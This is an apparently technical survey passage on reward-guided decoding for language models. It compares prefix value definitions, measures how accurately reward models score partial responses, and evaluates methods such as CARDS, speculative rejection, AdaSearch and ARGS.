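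The theorem would still hold under a weaker requirement, that the search keep the best response reachable. The best-completion value $V_{\max}$ meets this requirement. A prefix has the highest possible $V_{\max}$ exactly when it can still lead to a top-scoring response, so always choosing the token with the highest $V_{\max}$ ends at such a response. If tokens tie for the highest value, any of them will do, because each can still lead to the top reward. Rashid and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding guarantee for their method, in the limit of unlimited training data and a sufficiently expressive network. The best-completion value is not score-consistent, since it places A strictly above B.

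Score consistency is more reasonable as a training heuristic than as a definition. A preference dataset contains only a few responses per prompt, and most openings longer than a few words occur only once, so few of the conflicts that force ties appear in the data. When a conflict does appear, no model can satisfy all the preferences involved. Xie and colleagues measure consistency as the share of preference pairs in which the preferred response's prefix scores strictly higher, and they expect a fully consistent model to reach 100%. But if the data consisted of two pairs, one preferring the response with reward 6 to the one with reward 4 and the other preferring the response with reward 4 to the one with reward −6, no model could exceed 50% at the point where A and B diverge. After training for consistency, their largest model reached 64.7% on 50-token prefixes. They do not estimate how much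 of the shortfall comes from such conflicts.

They also caution that optimising strictly for consistency could damage a reward model's grasp of meaning. In their test, large language models standing in for human judges preferred the opening of the better response in fewer than 45% of pairs at 5 tokens and fewer than 65% at 50. The low figure at 5 tokens may partly reflect identical openings, because judges could declare a tie and the formula counts ties as disagreement. Even so, a reader often cannot tell from a few words which answer will be better, and the definition does not account for that uncertainty.

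### Should the value depend on the base model?

The average and the soft value both depend on how the base model tends to finish a text, while the best-completion value does not. In 2025, Rashid and colleagues argued that a prefix value should be independent of the base model. They reason that steering is meant to improve that model, so it makes little sense to base the guide on the model's habits. If the base model tends to continue a promising opening badly, the opening gets a lower average score, even though the fault lies with the continuation. They use the example with rewards 6, −6 and 4 to prove that learning the average can rank a prefix of the best response below another prefix.

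The case for making a prefix's score depend on the base model starts from the target distribution $\pi^*$, whose formula contains $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The derivation shows that the exact prefix value is an expectation over base-model completions, so a value that ignored the base model could not reproduce $\pi^*$ in general. Rashid and colleagues hold the average to the standard that a prefix of the best response should never rank below another prefix. The soft value also fails this standard, because it puts B first at $\beta = 0.1$. Their standard therefore conflicts with the penalised objective itself, not only with the average as an approximation to it.

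The two sides are easier to compare if the base model's chance of finishing A well can vary. Call this chance $p$, so that A leads to 6 with probability $p$ and to −6 otherwise:

| Value | Prefers A to B when |
|---|---|
| Average | $p$ is above 83% |
| Soft value, β = 0.1 | $p$ is above 74% |
| Soft value, β = 1 | $p$ is above 13.5% |
| Best completion | $p$ is above zero |

Suppose $p$ is 1%. At $\beta = 1$, making the good ending nearly certain incurs a penalty of about $\log 100 \approx 4.6$, which leaves A with a soft value of 1.4, below B's 4. If the reward is exactly what someone wants, the penalty serves no purpose and A is the better choice. But the penalty guards against the reward model's mistakes, and taking a maximum over all completions tends to select ones the model overrates.

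Scoring a prefix by its best completion has another weakness in open-ended writing, where a response can recover from nearly any opening. After "Start by scrubbing", a response can still say that this is a common error and that blotting works better. The best completions of the two openings may earn almost the same reward, so $V_{\max}$ barely separates them. The average and the soft value depend on how likely the base model is to recover, which is often the main difference between a good opening and a bad one.

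Part of the objection still applies to the average. The average is low for A because it is calculated as if the base model will finish the text without help, although the decoder will keep steering. The soft value removes that assumption but still depends on the base model, because it includes a penalty for steering away from that model.

Rashid and colleagues (2024) object on practical grounds that a value function trained on one base model's completions must be retrained on new completions for each new base model, which gives up some of the convenience of steering at decoding time. But Mudgal and colleagues report that the benefits of their prefix scorer carried over to a base model not used in its training, with no further tuning.

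The effect of changing the base model depends on which value is used. If a new model finished prefix A well 90% of the time, up from 50%, A's average would rise from 0 to 4.8 and overtake B's average of 4. A's soft value at $\beta = 1$, already higher than B's, would rise only from 5.3 to 5.9.

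## How accurate are ordinary reward models partway through a response?

In April 2026, Nikulkov cut both responses of each preference pair in half and checked whether reward models still scored the preferred one higher. The seven models, six starting from Qwen3 checkpoints and one from Llama 3.1 8B, were trained only on complete responses. Training was one pass over 90% of Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a public set of preference pairs, and the remaining 10% was the test set.

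| Starting model | Accuracy, full responses | Accuracy, first halves | Mean squared step | Mean squared distance from final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 5.35 | 10.70 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% | 3.91 | 6.22 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% | 8.12 | 20.58 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 4.27 | 10.68 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 60.1% | 1.79 | 5.16 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 0.99 | 2.10 |
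| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 9.18 | 13.62 |

Models with up to 8 billion parameters are at or near chance on the halves. With roughly 8,000 test pairs, the standard error of a 50% result is about half a percentage point, so a few of these figures differ detectably from chance, including one that is below 50%. None differs by enough to be much use to a decoder. Accuracy on full responses is a poor guide to accuracy on the halves. The Llama model, for example, gets 92.6% of complete pairs right and 51.1% of the halves.

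The two largest models do better, at 60.1%. Their size may be the reason, but Nikulkov also halved the batch size for these two, which doubles the number of weight updates in one pass over the data, so the table can't show whether size or the extra updates explain the improvement.

The result doesn't seem specific to the Skywork data. Nikulkov trained Llama reward models on HH-RLHF, Skywork and UltraFeedback (another public preference dataset) and tested each on all three. On the first halves of responses, accuracy ranged from 48.9% to 53.8% across the nine combinations of training and test data.

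Nikulkov's paper also gives two sets of results for an ordinary Llama reward model trained and tested on Skywork, which hint at what the missing experiment with different random seeds would show. Both sets have 92.6% accuracy on full responses, but one has 51.1% accuracy on halves and a mean squared step of 9.18, while the other has 53.4% and 7.98. Nikulkov doesn't explain the discrepancy. If the figures come from separate training runs, they fit the idea that training determines the final scores but only loosely constrains the earlier ones, though two averages are weak evidence.

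### Most of the movement is noise

The mean squared step is the average squared change in score from one token to the next. For the Llama model it is 9.18, so a typical step is about 3 points. A complete response that scores 3 points higher than another has a 95% chance of being preferred, so a single ordinary token can change the score by as much as the gap between a good response and a clearly worse one.

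Scores should move somewhat between tokens, since a word can change an answer's prospects, but only by a limited amount. If each prefix score equalled the average final reward of the responses that begin that way, the steps would be uncorrelated, and their expected squares would add up to the variance of the final reward for that prompt. Over 100 tokens, a mean squared step of 9.18 adds up to 918, which would require final rewards with a standard deviation of about 30 points. But in the last column, this model's intermediate scores differ from its final ones by only about 3.7 points (the square root of 13.62), so most of the movement must be noise that later steps undo.

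Qwen3 32B has the smoothest scores of the seven models but still fails this check. Its steps would require a standard deviation of about 10 points, while its intermediate scores typically differ from the final score by 1.4 points.

### How a fragment reads and where it leads

Xie and colleagues tested much shorter prefixes, using pairs from HH-RLHF. Ordinary reward models scored the opening of the preferred response higher in 57% of pairs when given 5 tokens of each response, and in 60% when given 50. The researchers also had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judge the fragments in place of humans, and the reward models agreed with these judges more than 65% of the time at every length.

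This suggests that the models score a fragment more on how it sounds than on how good the finished response is likely to be. For example, "Great question! Here is a complete guide to" sounds helpful but barely constrains what follows, while "That depends on the dye" may begin the better answer even though it sounds evasive. A reward model that scores the fragment as a piece of writing would give the first a higher score, and GPT-4 might too.

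A rough calculation supports this reading. At 50 tokens, the reward models match the label of the full response 60% of the time, and the language-model judges match it less than 65% of the time. If the two made their errors independently, they would agree in at most about 53% of pairs (0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35). They agree in more than 65%, so both must be responding to something in the fragments that the label doesn't reflect.

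The 5-token comparison is weaker evidence because some pairs may have identical openings. Such a pair counts as a miss against the label, but as agreement between the reward model and the judge if the judge calls a tie. If 10% of the pairs had identical openings and the judge called them all ties, removing them would raise agreement with the label from 57% to 63% and lower agreement with the judge from 65% to 61%, so the reward model would no longer agree more with the judge than with the label. Identical openings should be rare at 50 tokens.

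Xie and colleagues also measured the absolute difference between the two scores in each pair, which they take as a sign of the reward model's confidence. This gap grows as the prefix gets longer, and it grows faster in a larger model. UltraRM-13B reaches 63% of its maximum gap by 15 tokens, while the much smaller DeBERTa model needs about 35. But the gap can be just as large when the worse response scores higher. Accuracy rose by only 3 points between 5 and 50 tokens, so longer prefixes mostly widened the gap without making the model much better at picking the right response.

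### Better results against the model's own final score

Other measurements look far more favourable. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) generated responses to 50 HH-RLHF prompts in blocks of 32 tokens and scored the text after each block with a DeBERTa reward model. The correlation between that score and the finished response's score was 0.51 after one block and 0.97 after three. They conclude that partial rewards strongly predict final ones. They call the DeBERTa model a process reward model, which usually means one trained to judge intermediate steps, but it is a general-purpose preference model.

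Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *InCo-DPO* with ArmoRM, another preference reward model. They sampled five responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each instruction in UltraFeedback and scored the first 100 tokens of each. These scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the full-response scores. Wang and colleagues note that some responses were shorter than 100 tokens. For those, the partial and full texts were identical, so the scores matched automatically, which inflates the correlation.

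Differences between prompts probably also raise both correlations. A reward model's scores can be generally higher for some prompts than for others, and this variation counts as successful prediction when the correlation is calculated across prompts. Neither paper describes removing these differences, which don't help with decoding.

The larger difference from the earlier tests is what the partial scores are compared with. Quamar and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compare them with the same model's final scores, while Nikulkov and Xie and colleagues compare them with preference labels. The two kinds of result can be compatible. Quamar and colleagues report a Kendall's τ (a rank correlation) of 0.42 after one block. Ignoring ties, this means that the partial and final scores put about 71% of pairs in the same order. On HH-RLHF, the final scores from Nikulkov's Llama model match the labels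 only about 72% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the partial scores should match the labels in about 59% of pairs (0.71 × 0.72 + 0.29 × 0.28). This is close to what Xie and colleagues found, although the figures come from different models and the independence is an assumption.

That calculation doesn't explain Nikulkov's results, where accuracy is near chance even with half of a response, but the form of the input might. Nikulkov scored bare prefixes, whereas DeBERTa's tokeniser by default adds a separator to the end of even unfinished text. Wang and colleagues must also have formatted truncated responses like complete ones, because ArmoRM gave identical scores to "partial" and full texts when the text was short. The better results may therefore come from formatting prefixes as finished responses. If so, the quality of a prefix score could depend heavily on a formatting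 choice that decoding papers rarely discuss. But the studies also differ in their data, models and measures, so this remains a conjecture until someone scores the same prefixes in both formats.

### How much of the answer is already in the first half?

No scorer could reach 100% on these tests, because a prefix does not determine its ending. Take two prefixes, and let $q$ be the probability, given both of them, that the first one belongs to the preferred response. The best possible scorer picks the likelier side every time and is right with probability $\max(q, 1-q)$. Its accuracy over the whole test set is

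$$A_{\max} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(q,\,1-q)\big]$$

If half the pairs had $q = 0.9$ and the other half had $q = 0.5$, the highest achievable accuracy would be 70%, and a model at 68% would be close to the best possible. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a model is poor or is good but lacks information.

A reward model may score prefixes poorly because the model is flawed or because the prefixes lack information. Testing a better scorer on the same prefixes can distinguish these causes, because the best accuracy possible from those prefixes must be at least about as high as that scorer's accuracy on held-out pairs. On the Skywork halves, Nikulkov's models reach up to 88.9% with added training on prefixes. The ordinary 32B model's low accuracy of 60.1% is therefore due mainly to the model, and little of it to missing information.

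A second comparison in Nikulkov's paper uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes a language model on preference pairs. A text's score is then proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the tuned model to that under the original. These models learned only from pairs of complete responses, yet they got between 73.6% and 79.8% of the halves right. The score is a sum over tokens, and every term comes from next-token probabilities that must add up to one, so training has less freedom to divide the total arbitrarily. On full responses, the DPO models' accuracy was 78.2% to 84.4%, lower than that of ordinary reward models of the same size.

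In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found further evidence that the openings of responses contain much of the information about which response is better. They trained reward models on truncated Skywork responses, keeping the original labels, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. Training on the first 40% of each response gave an accuracy of 76.4%, against 75.9% for training on full responses. Training on the first 25% gave 69.9%. Although the overall scores for 40% and full responses were close, training on 40% lowered accuracy on chat from 81% to 70% and raised accuracy on reasoning from 70% to 81%.

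Qi and colleagues also report results for reward models trained on UltraFeedback. Average accuracy was 88% when the models were trained on full responses, 87% when they were trained on the first 40% of each response, and 70.5% when they were trained on the first 10%. The researchers don't make clear whether they also truncated the test responses. If they did, the models trained on the first 10% predicted much better from that portion than ordinary reward models do from the first half.

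Even on full responses, reward models are less accurate on HH-RLHF than on Skywork, where accuracy exceeds 90%. With ordinary training, Nikulkov's Llama model reached 72.2% on full HH-RLHF responses and 53.3% on halves. Training on prefixes raised its accuracy on halves to 66.1%. So the 60% that Xie and colleagues found at 50 tokens on HH-RLHF is a better result than the same accuracy on Skywork.

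Cutting each response at its halfway point also reveals which full response is longer, because half of a long response is longer than half of a short one. A decoder never has this information. If annotators tended to favour long answers, a scorer could use length to predict their preferences without understanding either text. Xie and colleagues avoid most of this problem by cutting both responses after the same number of tokens.

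The ceiling also depends on using the label of one finished response as the target. A prefix's value is fixed for a given base model and reward model, so a scorer could in principle rank prefixes perfectly by value even though the ending is unknown. Ranking errors then come from the scorer or from estimating the value with too few rollouts.

### Unrelated responses and siblings

Accuracy on unrelated responses may be a poor predictor of accuracy on the sibling prefixes that token-level decoding compares, which differ only in their last token. Two unrelated openings can differ in tone, format, length and whether they refuse the request, and any of these differences may indicate which response is better, but sibling prefixes have none of them.

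Siblings often deserve nearly equal scores. A reply that opens with "Start" and one that opens with "Begin" have nearly the same prospects, so noise in the scores can easily exceed the true difference. For the Llama model in Nikulkov's table, a typical step of 3 points becomes 4.5 after ARGS multiplies it by $w = 1.5$. If two siblings differed by that much, the reward term could overturn a 90-to-1 preference of the base model. Lowering $w$ would reduce the noise and any real signal by the same factor.

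The comparison could also be easier than it appears from these numbers. Siblings share the same preceding text, so any error that comes from that text cancels when the program subtracts one score from the other. The steps in Nikulkov's table are measured along a single response, and part of each step may be common to every candidate at that position. Some single tokens also matter a great deal. After "On wool, bleach is", the candidates "safe" and "harmful" lead to very different advice, and a reward model that scores only how the fragment reads might still give the correct one a higher score.

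Sibling scores can move closer together as the prefixes grow, even though Xie and colleagues found that the gap between unrelated responses widens. Quamar and colleagues measured the variance of scores among sampled candidates at each block position, apparently with the earlier blocks held fixed. It fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second and was down more than 75% by the fourth. A fixed $w$ would then give the reward about half as much influence over the fourth block as over the first. The variance measures only how far apart the scores are, not whether the highest-scoring candidate is the best one.

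There seems to be no published test of an ordinary reward model on partial responses that differ only in their last token. The closest test is in *VinePPO* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning. It samples five possible next steps from a shared partial solution and checks whether the step with the highest true value also gets the highest predicted value. Random choice would succeed 20% of the time. Unlike the value network, which is trained to predict the final reward from a partial solution, estimates based on rollouts identified the best step with high accuracy throughout training. An ordinary reward model is not trained on partial solutions as the value network is, and the test compares reasoning steps, which are much longer than tokens.

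*MCTS-KBQA* (2025), a paper on answering questions from a knowledge base, shows why the choice of measure matters. It uses a quick heuristic, based on the information gained from a step, to rank the candidates in each sibling set, and compares the ranking with values estimated from final answers. On one dataset, the heuristic ranked the best candidate first in 68% of sets, but its rank correlation with the true order was only 0.11. Greedy decoding needs only the top candidate, whereas sampling depends on every candidate's score.

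Some developers have started to train scorers on pairs of continuations of the same partial solution, because a search compares such continuations. *MASPRM* (2025) does this for systems of several cooperating language models, and *MedCoast* (2026) does it for biomedical questions.

Nobody has tested ordinary reward models this way, perhaps partly because it takes so many rollouts. If final rewards have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 1-point difference between two siblings' averages takes about 32 rollouts from each (using two standard errors as the threshold), and detecting a 0.1-point difference takes about 3,200 from each.

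## Does choosing where to score make prefix scores reliable?

Nikulkov tested reward models on responses cut at the midpoint, often partway through a sentence, and most did little better than chance. Where the cuts fell may have been part of the problem. A reward model trained only on complete responses might still work on fragments that read like complete text. If so, developers could keep the model as it is and change only the points in the text at which the decoding program calls it.

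### Cutting where the next word is hard to predict

CARDS takes this approach. Li and colleagues end a segment when the base model becomes unsure what comes next, which they measure by the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{1:t-1}) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{1:t-1})$$

The entropy is zero when one token is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. When $H(t)$ reaches a threshold, the segment ends at the token before position $t$. The threshold for LLaMA 7B was 3.0, the entropy of a choice among about 20 equally likely tokens. For Mistral 7B it was 2.0, which corresponds to about 7 equally likely tokens. Li and colleagues recommend a threshold that splits each response into 5 to 10 segments. The program also ends any segment that reaches a maximum length, such as 32 tokens.

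The rule relies on earlier findings that language models are usually confident within a unit of meaning and uncertain at the first token of the next. Another reason to expect it to help is that adding a nearly certain token hardly changes a prefix's average value. By waiting until a predictable stretch ends, the program can give the reward model more complete text with almost the same value. But high entropy doesn't always mark the end of a thought. After "Blot it with", the next word could be "water", "vinegar", "salt" or "a", so the rule might cut the text just before the word that matters.

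When a segment ends, CARDS accepts it with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \exp\left(\frac{r(x, y_{1:t}) - \tau(t)}{c}\right)\right\}$$

The tolerance $c$, which corresponds to $1/\beta$, was 0.7 in the main experiments, so the program accepts a segment 1 point below the threshold about 24% of the time and one 2 points below about 6% of the time. The threshold rises with the length of the text:

$$\tau(t) = r_0 + \frac{t}{n}(r^* - r_0), \qquad r_0 = (1-\alpha)\, r(x) + \alpha\, r^*$$

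Here $r^*$ is the target reward, $r(x)$ is the score of the prompt alone, and $n$ is the full length. For LLaMA 7B, Li and colleagues used $r^* = 8.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. If a prompt scored 2, the threshold would start at 5.25, reach about 6.9 halfway through, and end at 8.5. The threshold rises because longer prefixes tend to score higher.

This kind of threshold depends on the absolute level of the scores, which Bradley-Terry training does not determine for any given prompt. If a reward model scored every response to some prompt 3 points higher than usual, CARDS would accept nearly everything and steer very little. Including $r(x)$ in the starting threshold may offset part of this shift, but the target is the same for every prompt.

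### How good is the evidence for the entropy rule?

Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of a LLaMA 7B reward model on HH-RLHF prefixes made up of whole segments. In their graphs, prefix accuracy is closest to full-response accuracy when the segments are entropy-based and the reward model is an ordinary one. The Pearson correlation between prefix and full-response rewards is also higher for entropy-based segments than for fixed-length ones. Both results hold on UltraFeedback with a different reward model.

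These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of the cutting rule. Two of the alternatives in the accuracy test also use a different kind of score, one from the language model's evaluation of its own text and the other from a DPO model's probabilities. In a related test of the average reward for rejected responses, Li and colleagues score the first half of the segments under the entropy rule but the first half of the tokens under the fixed-length rule. If early segments tend to be longer than later ones, the entropy rule gives the reward model more text.

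Two other experiments on Mistral 7B vary the cutting rule during generation. In one, the program generates four responses at once and cuts them all when their average entropy passes the threshold, so many cuts must fall in the wrong place for individual responses. In the other, the program ends a segment at each full stop.

| Segment ends when | Reward score | GPT-4 score | Claude 3 score | Base-model calls | Reward-model calls |
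|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The response's own entropy is high | 12.17 | 7.66 | 8.12 | 568 | 29 |
| The average entropy of four responses is high | 9.74 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 927 | 15 |
| The program writes a full stop | 13.44 | 7.80 | 8.19 | 880 | 39 |

Sharing the cuts lowered the reward even though the base model did 63% more work, which suggests that placement matters. But it also halved the number of reward-model calls, so the program had fewer chances to reject a bad segment. Cutting at full stops gave the best scores in all three columns but took 55% more base-model calls. The entropy rule's advantage over this much simpler rule therefore seems to be speed.

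A higher reward doesn't show that the prefix scores were accurate either. In an earlier version of the experiments, CARDS raised Mistral 7B's average reward from 5.05 to 12.49, but its GPT-4 score rose only from 7.05 to 7.65 and its Claude 3 score from 7.89 to 8.05, both on a ten-point scale. When Li and colleagues rescored the Mistral responses with the LLaMA reward model, which CARDS had not used during generation, the average was 6.14 with CARDS and 6.05 without it.

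Li and colleagues argue that prefix scores estimate the average final reward, partly on the grounds that developers usually fine-tune reward models from the base model. But in their original derivation of the sampling rule, they assume that the two are equal. Correlation can't confirm this, because it ignores scale. If every prefix score were exactly half the average final reward, the two would correlate perfectly, but CARDS would steer at half the intended strength.

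### Discarding the weakest drafts

Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, use prefix scores only to decide which responses to abandon. They noticed that best-of-N wastes memory on a graphics processor (GPU). Each response takes up more memory as it grows, so a batch small enough to finish leaves much of the memory empty at the start. Speculative rejection fills that space:

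1. The program starts many more responses than the GPU has memory to finish.
2. When memory is about to run out, it runs the reward model on every response so far.
3. It stops a fixed share of them, those with the lowest scores, and continues the rest.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the remaining responses are finished, and returns the one with the highest final reward.

Step 3 sets its cut-off at a quantile of the scores for one prompt, so adding a constant to all of those scores doesn't change which ones pass. The final choice depends only on finished text.

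Sun and colleagues, for example, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write 1,000 responses to a request for help with robbing a bank account online, and scored each at token 256. Stopping every response that scored lower at that point than the eventual winner would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and still returned the same answer, although no program could identify that cut-off in advance. If the 85.5% refers to the text after token 256, and the responses were of similar length, then around 145 of the 1,000 scored at least as high as the eventual winner at that point. In that case, keeping only the top-scoring prefix would very likely have lost the winner, but dropping the bottom half would have kept it.

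Sun and colleagues found that best-of-N needs 16 to 32 GPUs to reach the reward that speculative rejection reaches on one. They could generate 120 full responses at once on one GPU, and repeatedly doubled $N$ up to 3,840, which takes the equivalent of 32 GPUs. The 16-to-32 range comes from the base version of Llama-3-8B with a reward model built on Mistral 7B. The instruction-tuned version gained less from speculative rejection because it writes shorter responses, which allow fewer rounds of rejection.

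Part of the saving may come from software, since Sun and colleagues wrote their own inference system but ran best-of-N with a standard library function. But faster software doesn't explain why the surviving responses are better than average. If the prefix scores carried no information, step 3 would discard responses at random, and the survivors would be no better on average than an ordinary best-of-N sample of the same size.

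GPT-4-Turbo, as an outside judge, preferred the results to those of best-of-120 in 69% of comparisons for Mistral 7B, 74% for Llama-3-8B and 56% for Llama-3-8B's instruction-tuned version. The same comparison for best-of-3,840 gave 76%, 59% and 53%.

### Fixed blocks can work too

Quamar and colleagues consider entropy-based cuts an unnecessary overhead. Their method, AdaSearch, samples several candidates for the next 32-token block, keeps the one with the highest prefix score, and repeats this until the response has 128 tokens. It draws more candidates for the early blocks. One schedule draws 64 for the first block, then 32, 16 and 8. That makes 120 blocks, the same number of tokens as best-of-30.

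Quamar and colleagues tested eight language models on HH-RLHF and used GPT-4.1 to compare each method's responses with unsteered ones. Averaged over the models, front-loaded schedules won 77% of comparisons, a uniform 30 candidates per block won 75%, back-loaded schedules won 73%, and best-of-30 won 70%. So scoring pieces of a response can help even when the cuts ignore meaning, at least with the DeBERTa reward model used here. They didn't include CARDS among their baselines, so the results don't show which way of cutting is better.

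The task also suited early scoring. Quamar and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to judge only how harmless each response was, and the first 32 tokens of a reply to a harmful request often show whether it will refuse. AdaSearch also beat best-of-30 on grade-school mathematics for seven of the eight models, but that test used a reward model trained on individual reasoning steps, so the result is weak evidence about models trained on complete responses.

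### Correlation rises even without foresight

Quamar and colleagues justify scoring fixed blocks by noting that the correlation between partial and final rewards rose from 0.51 after one block to 0.97 after three (Kendall's τ reached 0.84).

Much of this rise would occur with almost any score. Suppose that each token adds an independent amount to a running total, with the same variance every time. The correlation between the total after $t$ tokens and the total after all $T$ is then

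$$\rho = \sqrt{t/T}$$

For a response of 128 tokens, this gives a correlation of 0.50 after one block of 32 and 0.87 after three. Quamar and colleagues report almost exactly the first figure and a somewhat higher second one. A program that counted exclamation marks could produce the same pattern, because the final count includes the marks already written. Such a correlation shows only that early scores agree with the final score, without showing that either measures quality.

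Sun and colleagues tested something close to this case by replacing the reward with the average log-probability per token, which made a prefix's score part of the final score. Speculative rejection still worked well, running 12 to 77 times as fast as best-of-3,840, depending on the model. Li and colleagues also found that prefix rewards were more closely related to full-response rewards at three quarters of the length than at one quarter, but by then there is little computation left to save and little text left to steer.

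The candidates that a decoder compares are also more alike than the texts in these tests. In AdaSearch, all candidates for the third block share the first 64 tokens, so that part of the score can't help choose among them. In the running-total model, the correlation between prefix score and final score is $\sqrt{32/64} \approx 0.71$ among these candidates, compared with 0.87 among texts that share no prefix. When the decoder is choosing the first token of a 128-token response, the correlation is 0.09.

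A low correlation can occur even when the scorer isn't at fault. In this model, if the increments average zero, the running total equals the expected final reward, so choosing the sibling with the highest total is the best available policy even when the correlation is 0.09. The rest of the variation in the final reward comes from text that hasn't been written yet. Correlation with a single finished response reflects both this unavoidable uncertainty and the scorer's own errors.

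### Easy prompts and hard prompts

Differences between prompts inflate pooled correlations and can make a useless score look good. Suppose the average reward varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, and rewards within a prompt vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that a prefix score equals the prompt's average reward plus unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1. The reward and the prefix score share a variance of 4, and each has a total variance of 5, so the pooled correlation is 0.8. But within any one prompt the correlation is zero, so a decoder could not use the score to choose between candidates.

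Of the methods covered here, only speculative rejection has correlations that clearly avoid this problem. In an appendix to *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun and colleagues calculate Pearson and Kendall correlations separately for each of 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following dataset. They show the results as distributions and describe the relation as positive. They expect its strength to vary between prompts, and suggest discarding unfinished responses more aggressively where it is strong.

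Li and colleagues report correlations for HH-RLHF as a whole. The dataset has only two responses per prompt, so a correlation within a single prompt could only be 1 or −1 (unless there is a tie). A simple alternative would be to count how often the prefix scores put the two responses in the same order as the final scores. Quamar and colleagues don't mention separating prompts. If they used one response for each of their 50 prompts, all the variation is between prompts, and the 95% confidence interval around their correlation of 0.51 runs from about 0.27 to 0.69.

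### Rejecting the worst is easier than picking the best

The per-prompt evidence supports speculative rejection better than it would support ARGS, because discarding weak candidates requires a much less accurate score than finding the strongest one. Suppose a program has 100 unfinished responses to one prompt, and prefix scores and final rewards are normally distributed. The table gives the approximate chance that the response with the highest final reward survives each kind of selection.

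| Correlation within the prompt | Survives if the program drops the lower half | Survives if the program keeps only the top prefix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 10% |

Losing the best response also matters little if the second-best survives. If prefix scores have a correlation of 0.5 with final scores, dropping the lower-scoring half of 100 prefixes and finishing the rest gives an expected reward about 2.5 standard deviations above average, nearly the same as finishing all 100. Finishing only the top prefix gives about 1.25. Several rounds of rejection increase the risk, but later rounds use longer prefixes, and the final choice is always between finished responses.

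For this use the evidence is good enough. Sun and colleagues measured the correlation within prompts, and ordinary best-of-N needed many more GPUs to match the rewards their method achieved. The method uses less compute to get roughly what best-of-N would return, including any mistakes the reward model makes on finished text. The prefixes can also be long. The one in the bank-account example is 256 tokens, twice the length of a whole ARGS response.

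CARDS and AdaSearch use prefix scores to build the response and never compare finished alternatives, but they can gain reward at every segment. In the running-total model, best-of-30 yields a reward about 2 standard deviations above average, while choosing the best of 30 blocks four times yields a reward about 4 standard deviations above average for the same number of tokens. The published rewards fall short of this. For the model DeepSeek-7B on HarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions, Quamar and colleagues report an average reward of 0.18 without steering, 0.21 with best-of-30, 0.20 with 30 candidates per block and 0.23 with the front-loaded schedules. Block scores helped there, but much less than accurate prefix values would have. The better results with outside judges justify trying segment-level selection on similar tasks, especially where the opening shows whether the model will refuse.

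None of this evidence applies to choosing single tokens. ARGS chooses at every token, whether or not the text has reached a natural break, and it has no other finished response to use instead.

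## Why does decoding with these scores help on some tasks and hurt on others?

ARGS has improved dialogue and summaries, but it has made answers to maths problems worse and badly damaged long translations.

One suspected cause is *myopia*, a preference for text that scores well now over text that leads to a better complete response. Suppose a reply about the stained wool rug has reached "To remove the stain," and the next word is either "simply" or "first". "Simply" sounds confident, but every completion after it recommends bleach. "First" is plainer and always leads to advice to test a cleaner on a hidden corner before blotting. The table shows what ARGS does when it samples with $w = 1.5$ and $\tau = 1$.

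| Next word | Base probability | Prefix score | Reward of the finished response | Chance with these prefix scores | Chance with correct prefix values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| simply | 40% | 1.2 | −1 | 75% | 1% |
| first | 60% | 0.2 | 2 | 25% | 99% |

The prefix score for "simply" is 1 point higher, which multiplies its odds by $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, from 2:3 to about 3:1. Steering therefore lowers the average final reward from 0.8 to −0.25. Stronger steering lowers it further, because "simply" becomes even more likely (93% at $w = 3$).

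Random errors do less damage here than myopia. If the 1-point gap favoured either word with equal probability, the chance of "simply" would average 44%, and the average reward would fall only to 0.68. Random errors weaken the base model's preference, while myopia pushes towards the worse answer every time. Averaging the scores of several independently trained reward models would reduce the random errors but not a myopic bias that all the models share.

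Choosing one token at a time isn't myopic if the scores account for the rest of the response. A driver who always takes the road with the shortest remaining distance arrives by the shortest route, despite considering only one junction at a time. Similarly, suppose each prefix score equals the final reward the text would get if the base model finished it greedily. ARGS-greedy then departs from the base model's most likely token only when another token leads to a higher final reward, so it can't get a lower reward than ordinary greedy decoding, whatever the value of $w$. If the guiding model gives ARGS-greedy's output a lower reward than greedy decoding's, its prefix scores must be wrong, but the lower reward alone doesn't show whether noise or myopia is the cause.

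### Where ARGS helped

On HH-RLHF, Khanov and colleagues found that ARGS-greedy raised the average reward of a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B by 19.56% over greedy decoding. The percentage has little meaning because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary. The average reward with ARGS was 6.87, so the gain was about 1.1 points, and adding 5 to every score would have cut the percentage to about 10% without changing any response. The same reward model also guided the decoding, so the gain shows that ARGS produced text this model scores highly, which may not be better text.

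As an outside check, GPT-4 rated pairs of responses to 300 prompts. ARGS won or tied 64.33% of the comparisons with greedy decoding, but only 54.33% of those with ordinary top-$k$ sampling, which draws each token from the $k$ most probable. Because ties count in ARGS's favour, two equally good methods would each score above 50%. ARGS beat top-$k$ sampling more often than it lost only if fewer than about 9% of those comparisons were ties. The corresponding limit for greedy decoding is about 29%.

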